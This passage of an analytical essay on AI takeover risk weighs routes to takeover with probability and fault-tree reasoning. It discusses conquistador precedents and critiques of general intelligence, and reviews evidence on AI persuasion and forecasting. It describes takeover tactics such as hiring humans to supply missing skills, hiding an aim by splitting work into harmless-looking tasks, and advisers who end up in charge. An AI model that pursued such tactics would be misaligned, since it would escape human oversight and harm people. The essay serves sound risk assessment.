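Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four routes independently has a 10% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of takeover. If a critic proves that AI will never be persuasive enough for route C, three routes remain and the chance of takeover falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, a reduction of about a fifth.

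Now suppose that every route also needs good planning, and that there is an even chance that AI will ever plan well enough. If it does, each route has a 10% chance of success, for a total of 34%. Halving that to account for the doubt about planning gives 17%. An even chance that AI will lack an ability that every route needs therefore lowers the estimate more than certainty that it will lack persuasive ability does.

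Multiplying 34% by one half would wrongly count the doubt about planning twice if the 10% estimate for each route came from imagining the whole route, planning included. That estimate already allows for the possibility that AI plans badly. Each route then has a 20% chance if AI can plan and no chance if it cannot, so the total is half of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 30%.

The 30% is lower than 34% because the routes are no longer independent. If AI cannot plan, they all fail together. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the simple formula for combining cut sets only for cases where no component belongs to more than one of them, but in the table coordination, planning and production each belong to two routes. In their extreme example, both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, which has a probability of 0.1. Treating the inputs as independent gives 0.01 instead of the correct 0.1.

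If four routes to takeover each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 10%, if they all succeed or fail together, and 40%, if no two could succeed in the same circumstances. In the 10% case, closing one route doesn't lower the total, because the other routes would succeed whenever that one would have. In a less extreme case, AI has a 20% chance of meeting a requirement that all four routes share, and each route then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total is 18.75%, and closing one route lowers it only to 17.5%. As the routes depend more on a shared requirement, a critic gains less by closing one route and more by showing that AI won't meet that requirement.

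Some common causes do not appear in anyone's list. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a spare part from the same manufacturer as the part it replaces, so that one defect can disable both. Similarly, if banks, power companies and armies all bought their security software from one supplier, a single flaw could open several seemingly separate routes to takeover.

Evidence about one ability can also be evidence about another. Suppose AI turns out to be a mediocre persuader because it understands people poorly. It will then probably also be worse at planning against human opponents, so the estimate should fall by more than the seven points in the example. Mediocre persuasion would not be evidence of worse planning if the cause were instead that people rarely change their minds for anyone.

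### Abilities that can replace each other

The table lists what each route needs, but not who has to supply it. An AI that is bad at persuading legislators could pay a lobbying firm. Economists call two things substitutes if one can take the place of the other, and complements if each is useful only together with the other. In a fault tree, substitutes go under an OR gate and complements under an AND gate. A cap on an AI's own persuasive skill blocks route C only if nothing can substitute for that skill.

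In intermediate cases, a route might need any two of money, hacking and persuasion. The computer's memory is similar, since it fails if any two of its three units fail, which engineers draw with a "voting" gate. Capping one of the three abilities would leave the route open, but capping two would close it. A critic who tested the caps one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the abilities mattered.

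To hire people for skills it lacks, an AI needs money, a way to communicate, and people who will do the work without asking its purpose or despite knowing it. So even if hiring can replace many of the AI's missing skills, it may depend on a few things that the AI cannot replace.

An AI would find it harder to hire people for planning than for most other skills. A human strategist who designed a takeover for an AI would have to know the plan's purpose, and would be well placed to redirect it. If the strategist stayed in charge, the outcome would be a human dictatorship rather than an AI takeover. The AI could conceal its aim by dividing the work into harmless-looking parts for different people, but dividing it up would itself require planning. A limit on planning is therefore a more promising objection than a limit on persuasion, if there is good evidence that the limit exists and is low enough.

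### Three conquests

For a 2020 AI Impacts essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose three cases from the early sixteenth century in which a small group won with only a few advantages.

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, against an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage, had to fight his way out of the capital in 1520, and returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.
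- **Francisco Pizarro** arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months and then had him killed. The Spanish went on to rule through puppets, and their control was complete by 1572.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents who had more cannon than he did.

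Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. He doubts that the Spaniards' equipment was enough on its own. If Cortés had given it to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggests they would have lacked the diplomatic and strategic skill that the Europeans had acquired in earlier conquests. On this account, technology and cunning were complements, and native allies substituted for Spanish soldiers.

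Kokotajlo later set out the mechanism in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror doesn't need to be stronger than everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. If this is right, comparing an AI's initial resources with the output of the whole world, as the reading group did, overestimates what the AI needs to take over. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which one human side has AI advisers, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

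None of the conquerors was superior to his opponents in general, so the cases are some evidence that takeover does not require general superiority. They are not evidence that it can be done without general ability, because Cortés was better than the Aztecs at a few things and roughly their equal at everything else, including planning, learning and talking to people through interpreters. An AI with comparable all-round competence and a few clear advantages would resemble him, but a brilliant hacker that could not plan would not.

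Kokotajlo also selected his cases for their success. He denies cherry-picking them, because after finding the first two he predicted that he would find a third, and then found Afonso. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to a dozen expeditions in the Americas that found little and starved. Three successes and a rough guess at the number of failures are not enough to estimate a success rate that could be applied to AI.

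#### Disease

In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his successor, and two surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro found. Barnett added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. He attributed the difference to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases.

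Kokotajlo at first accepted a restriction to "times of chaos & disruption", but after reading three history books he withdrew it and said his original claims were correct. Afonso's campaign partly supports him, since no epidemic helped the Portuguese. But Afonso only wanted ports and never tried to rule the empires behind them, so his case looks the least like a takeover. In the two cases where the conquerors ended up ruling an empire, disease had weakened it. Those two cases are therefore better evidence about AI in a disordered world than in a stable one, unless the AI can cause the disorder itself.

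#### Allies

Historians also question whether the Spaniards were the main actors. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2023), Matthew Restall disputes the idea that a small number of Spaniards brought down great empires. Their native allies vastly outnumbered them, and native people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), likewise credits tens of thousands of Mesoamerican guides, fighters and translators.

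Kokotajlo accepts that most of Cortés's army was native, putting the share at 98%, and regards the recruitment of so many allies as the achievement that needs explaining. The disagreement is about who was using whom. A review in Not Even Past of Restall's later work reports that the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, chose the route to the Aztec capital and planned a massacre on the way, at Cholula, to punish a city that had deserted them for the Aztecs. According to HistoryNet, Restall thinks Cortés was "a mediocre captain" who was lucky and survived. If so, his success owed little to superior cunning, and the war is better described as one local coalition defeating another with foreign help.

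That reading weakens the inference from skill to conquest, but it still leaves some cause for concern. The Spaniards were junior partners in someone else's war, but they later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the region. They ended up ruling both sides, perhaps without having been much cleverer than either. AI systems that rival governments had brought in as advisers and weapons operators could be in a similar position.

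The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru took much longer than the popular story suggests. According to ICT's report on a talk by Restall, the Spanish needed decades to control even the core areas, always with native allies, and revolts continued into the modern era. An AI that gained power at that pace would depend on human partners for most of the time, and they would have many chances to notice what was happening and change sides.

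## The objection that general intelligence does not exist or cannot be built

Many critics of takeover arguments dispute claims about general intelligence. Some hold that no mind, human or artificial, is general, so it makes no sense to say that a machine will surpass people in general intelligence. Others accept human intelligence as a meaningful target but think engineers can't reach it. Under the route test, either claim defeats the takeover argument only if it rules out something every route needs.

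### Intelligence has many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the first kind of objection in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each with its own scale.
2. Nobody has a measure that combines these scales into one.
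3. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning.
4. Every design involves trade-offs, so no single system will do everything better than people do.

Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but that doesn't make it smarter than a human. He compares AI with industrial machinery. Machines as a class outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

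Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. A system that was better than people on every scale would be smarter than them even without a combined measure. In step 4, Kelly denies that such a system will exist, and he may well be right. But he also expects AI to exceed people in many dimensions. His list of possible minds includes two that writers worried about takeover also describe: one that can copy itself many times, and one that can create a greater mind, which then creates an even greater one.

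Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied to Kelly in *Human Compatible* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees' survival depends on human decisions. Sotala likewise counts only the dimensions that matter for gaining power. Kelly's machinery comparison supports Russell and Sotala, since a tank can't climb a ladder or thread a needle, but a person on foot has little chance against one.

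None of the four illustrative routes requires an AI to be better than people at everything, so step 4 does not rule out any of them. It is an objection to the word "superhuman" and does not reduce the risk. Kelly puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero and supports efforts to make AI friendly.

### Every intelligence is specialised

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He added that every known intelligence is specialised, with octopuses specialised in being octopuses and humans in being human.

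Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn. He illustrates this with methods for predicting a coin that may be biased:

- One method always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and useless for one that lands heads 7% of the time.
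- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%. A few hundred flips are enough for it to learn either bias.
- A human can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

Each method is more general than the one before in a world where patterns tend to continue. Denying this requires treating every sequence as equally likely, which would mean still giving even odds on the next flip of a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row. The theorem is true, but it sets no useful limit on how general a mind can be in the actual world. Human intelligence, for example, was general enough to get people to the Moon, which octopuses have never reached.

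Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, revived the objection in a December 2025 podcast, saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search many sequences of moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

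*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper LeCun co-authored, responds that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair answer to Hassabis, but it doesn't help against the takeover argument, because most of the problems people can't handle have nothing to do with power.

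Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of "artificial general intelligence". They define this as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialists to beat generalists, because unrelated tasks compete for capacity within one model, and they suggest combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. A combination of specialists in hacking, persuasion and planning could follow any route to takeover that is open to a single general system.

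Although LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence", he thinks human-level machine intelligence is possible, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". His reason for not fearing such machines is that intelligent systems need not want to dominate, which is a claim about their goals.

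Specialisation would make people safer if they kept the specialised AI systems separate and did the coordinating themselves, because no single system would then have everything that a route to takeover requires. But people could later connect the systems.

### Chalmers's version without "intelligence"

The philosopher David Chalmers showed in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the case for runaway AI progress doesn't need the concept of intelligence. It needs only some capacity, G, that meets three conditions:

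- G is self-amplifying: an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G.
- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
- G correlates with the capacities that people care about, H.

If all three hold and nothing intervenes, H will grow along with G. Skill at designing AI systems is the obvious candidate for G, and H could include persuasion and strategy. G can be a narrow skill, so the argument doesn't depend on whether intelligence has a single dimension.

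But the argument now depends heavily on the third condition. If skill at AI design barely correlates with skill at strategy, a machine could become excellent at designing AI systems and remain a poor strategist.

### If abilities are only loosely correlated

The objection to generality is strongest as a claim about evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general the wider its range of goals and environments, but nobody has a principled way to list and weigh them all, so any overall score is arbitrary. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with occasional errors few humans would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle.

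Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with wider abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same is true of machines. By the same reasoning, AI's success with long-unsolved math problems is only weak evidence that it can persuade or strategize well.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports that AI benchmarks are weighted heavily towards abilities that systems have already mastered, and largely omit social reasoning, lifelong learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The paper suggests that AI abilities are uneven because some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, which leaves AI systems without a training signal for them. An AI that had to out-plan human opponents over several years would probably need some of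 these functions.

Suppose the scores of many AI systems in mathematics and in persuasion each follow a bell curve, and one system is three standard deviations above average in mathematics. If the correlation between the scores is 0.8, there is a 75% chance that the system is also more than two standard deviations above average in persuasion. If the correlation is 0.2, the chance is about 8%, compared with 2% for a system picked at random. A forecaster who inferred great persuasive skill from great mathematical skill should lower that estimate if the correlation is low.

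If AI abilities are only loosely correlated, takeover is less likely by routes that need several abilities and more likely where any one of several is enough. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of reaching the necessary level in each of three abilities. A route that needs all three has a 50% chance of being available if they always arrive together, but only 12.5% if they are independent. If any one of the three is enough for takeover, independence raises the chance from 50% to 87.5%. If every route needs planning as well as something else, the reduction probably matters more, and the estimated risk of takeover should fall.

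The estimated risk of takeover should not fall very far on this evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a philosophical case and do not measure correlations between AI abilities. Even a measured correlation would show only which abilities tend to occur together, and developers can train systems in persuasion and strategy directly if customers will pay for those skills. An AI that excelled at AI design might also build a specialist system for either.

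Uneven abilities can also make a system seem less dangerous than it is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a bizarre failure at one task doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding ability elsewhere. They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

### The claim that human-like AI is computationally intractable

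Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim a formal proof that nobody can feasibly build human-like cognition. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, such that

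Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that are human-like in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the situations. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as *n* grows. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, and Dr Ingenia may fail to find it much of the time. According to the theorem, even this is intractable.

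The proof starts from a different problem, which theorists already regard as intractable. Someone receives samples of paired data and is told that either a small program predicts them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, they could settle the question by running it on the samples and checking whether it finds a program that beats chance. Since no fast method can settle the question, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have one.

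Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this step is flawed because it requires her method to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently. Such data could include the output of cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so that nobody can learn the pattern. Human behaviour, such as playing chess by the rules, is far more orderly.

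Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also apply to problems that machines can already learn to solve. The mathematics would not change if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, yet neural networks have learned to label those photographs well. The proof would even make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A class of problems can be intractable in the worst case and still contain many easy ones.

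A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as scrambled data. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the written steps can go into the training data and may make learning easier. He claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI infeasible.

Even a corrected proof would not rule out any of the routes, because it would concern only imitating people from examples. A machine can surpass people without imitating them. Yudkowsky notes in his reply to Chollet that AlphaGo Zero reached a far superhuman level at Go in three days by playing against itself. Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI systems built in the near future "decoys", at best, for human cognition. That may be a good reason not to use them as models of the mind, but a system that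 is a poor model of the mind is still dangerous if it can break into a bank's computers.

### The claim that nobody can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose book is called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, have a more ambitious argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
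2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which keeps changing and depends on context.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no machine will ever have artificial general intelligence.

The argument's central formal concept is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Its example of a non-ergodic process, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round with equal chances. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But that average is a poor guide for a single player, who loses about 5% a round over a long run, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

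Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Good results in training guarantee good results later only if the later data come from the same distribution, and human life keeps producing situations the training data did not cover.

They also answer two theoretical arguments that general AI can be built. The first is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, but this doesn't mean that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. The second is that a universal computer might be able to simulate a brain, since brains are physical, but someone would first have to specify the state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. These answers are reasonable and show that neither argument proves general AI is achievable, but they don't prove that it is impossible.

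The weak step in the argument is inferring impossibility from the lack of a guarantee. People also have no guarantee of responding adequately when circumstances change, yet Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain does so without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are materialists, so they don't attribute it to anything non-physical. But if a brain can do this even though nobody has a full mathematical model of it, they need a further reason why no trained machine could.

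They predict that machines won't handle sequences that aren't in their training data. AI's solutions to open mathematical problems count against the broad form of this prediction, because the training data can't have contained them. They count less against a narrower claim about dealing with people, since the rules of mathematics don't change while someone is working on a proof.

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the benchmark scores that others cite against them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some reference solutions, which suggests the models had seen those solutions in training. Such contamination inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions,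 which lowers scores. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't show that the abilities are missing.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines can't handle changing situations of this kind would matter a great deal if it were true, because every route plausibly requires planning against human opponents in such situations. But an AI could win without a complete model of society if it planned better than its opponents, who don't have a complete model either. Landgrebe and Smith also allow that partial models work for limited purposes. Their argument therefore justifies some extra doubt about AI planning, and so a somewhat lower estimate.

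### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) accept for the sake of argument that machines could become superintelligent, but object that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Swoboda and colleagues cite Müller and Cannon's paper as one of the few scholarly critiques of that case.

Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them, in the premise that AI will surpass people and escape their control. In the premise that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. They allow that instrumental intelligence might be compatible with almost any goal. But they think that only a generally intelligent machine could threaten humanity, and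 that such a machine would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep a harmful goal.

A defender can avoid the ambiguity by using the instrumental sense throughout. The first premise then becomes the claim that machines will be much better than people at finding means to their ends in the domains that bring power. Müller and Cannon would deny that such machines are dangerous unless they can also question their goals. Bales and colleagues reply that, historically, people have threatened large parts of humanity without any transformative self-examination, and they ask why AI should be different.

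The route test supports this reply, because none of the illustrative routes requires an AI to reconsider its final goals. A planner does have to foresee that human opponents may reconsider theirs, but it can do that without reconsidering its own. To rebut the reply, Müller and Cannon would need to show that anything good at hacking, persuasion or strategy is also disposed to examine its own final goals. If they showed only that reflective machines become ethical, that would lower the risk from those machines but not from unreflective ones.

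## The objection that humans are already near the limit, tested on persuasion and forecasting

A critic may accept that AI will overtake people in most fields but still expect it to gain no great lead in a particular field that matters for power, because people already perform there about as well as anyone could. Writers on AI call the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance "headroom". Where there is no headroom, AI can match the best people but not exceed them, as in noughts and crosses, which an attentive child can play perfectly.

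### The argument from irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea to AI risk in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which describes AI as a "normal technology" in the way that electricity is. They expect AI capabilities to go on increasing indefinitely, so they don't propose a general ceiling. Their reasoning concerns particular tasks:

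1. The most notable limitation of human abilities is speed.
2. Speed is decisive in chess but in few real-world tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.
3. In many other tasks, much of the error is irreducible. It comes from randomness in the events themselves, so no amount of skill removes it.
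4. In forecasting and persuasion, trained humans are already close to that limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that these predictions are hard to make precise because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

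Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible forecaster can't avoid. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, which is the best possible average score, so all of that error is irreducible. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22, only 0.01 worse despite being ten percentage points off.

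But how much error is irreducible depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose the races that look like 70% from the polls are an equal mix of races with a 95% chance and races with a 45% chance, and that someone who reads every local newspaper can tell them apart. That person will score about 0.15. A team that can't improve on 0.21 may have reached the limit of its information, and a system that reads more may be able to reduce its error further.

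Chaos sets a firmer limit, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If errors double every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten weeks, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another ten weeks would take another thousandfold improvement. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days out for this reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that social systems, which include politics and war, also have a ceiling of predictability, but says that its real-world position is unknown.

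Even a planner with strictly limited foresight can reach distant goals by adjusting as conditions change. For example, a sailor who can't forecast next month's wind can cross an ocean by adjusting the sails every hour.

There is also an evolutionary reason to expect little room for improvement on human persuasion. Persuading others has probably helped people survive and have children for as long as they have had language, whereas skill at algebra has not. Evolution may therefore have brought human persuasion much closer to its limit than human mathematics. This is plausible, but it is a guess that experiments can check.

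### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated the position again. They were randomly assigned an AI model or a human and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured how many more points a persuader shifted people's ratings than the control conversation did.

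The human persuaders came from four increasingly formidable groups. Random laypeople came from an online panel. Selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

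| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI systems in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's results across all three experiments. Within that experiment, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. In coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

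AI outperformed the best individual human persuaders as well as the average. Of the 318 estimates Hackenburg and colleagues made for individual persuaders, the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

These results are strong evidence that humans are not near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers about policy. The debaters were among the best in the world and had money at stake, yet AI shifted people's views about 50% more than they did. Conversations with friends or doctors may be different, since trust makes a persuader more effective. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might also do better than the people in these experiments, particularly face to face.

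### Speed or skill

AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI systems to about the debaters' length and speed. With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way.

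Message for message, then, AI was about as persuasive as coached champions, and its advantage came from producing more in the same time. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained less, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

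This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human skill at persuasion is close to its limit, but doesn't establish it, because a later model might write better short messages. It also contradicts their view that speed seldom matters.

Someone assessing takeover risk needs to know whether AI wins arguments, whatever the reason, but the reason matters for defence. A messaging service could slow down or shorten automated replies. Human persuaders could also prepare longer replies in advance, which they couldn't do in the experiments because copy and paste was disabled.

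The amount of text also affects how far the lead can grow. Six and a half replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, which take roughly eight minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, more than half of a 14-minute conversation. AI can't treble its output again unless people read for much longer, so further large gains would probably have to come from better arguments or more frequent contact.

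### Acting against one's own interest

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A persuader can still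 get a single signature or vote while the effect is fresh, but keeping people's loyalty requires repeated conversations.

The donation result does not test the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier evaluation in which language models persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity unprompted, so persuading them to donate is little evidence that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly when only £1 is at stake.

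A proper test would try to persuade people to do something they would regret, such as handing over their savings or the password to their employer's network. Researchers could hardly let participants suffer the consequences, and participants who knew they were safe would not be acting against their interests. Some chatbot users have damaged their lives after becoming convinced that they had a special mission or a romance with the chatbot. These cases show that AI can have such effects on some people, who may have been unusually vulnerable, but not that it is more persuasive than a cult leader or a con artist.

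The prediction about self-interest therefore remains open, but an AI seeking power might seldom need to persuade people to act knowingly against their own interests. A contractor who rents out computers for a good fee is acting in his own interest as far as he knows, and so is an official who approves a system because she believes it is safe. A limit on persuading people to harm themselves knowingly would protect only against routes to power that require helpers to understand the harm and go ahead anyway.

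### AI against the best forecasters

Superforecasters, the people with the best records, can predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters can 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study that Hindustan Times cites. Ordinary human performance is therefore well below the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns the best trained people, and several contests now compare AI with them.

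The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 they answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from petrol prices to court cases. On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave. Zero is a tie, and a negative score is a win for the professionals. The scores since 2024 appear in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

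| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. At −0.26 the shortfall is about 0.3%, which could easily be luck. The best individual professionals still have some advantage, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, though that was down from nine in the spring.

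In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time. Other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

A third comparison is more disputed. ForecastBench mixes questions that software generates from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on it. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this reliance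 on old predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

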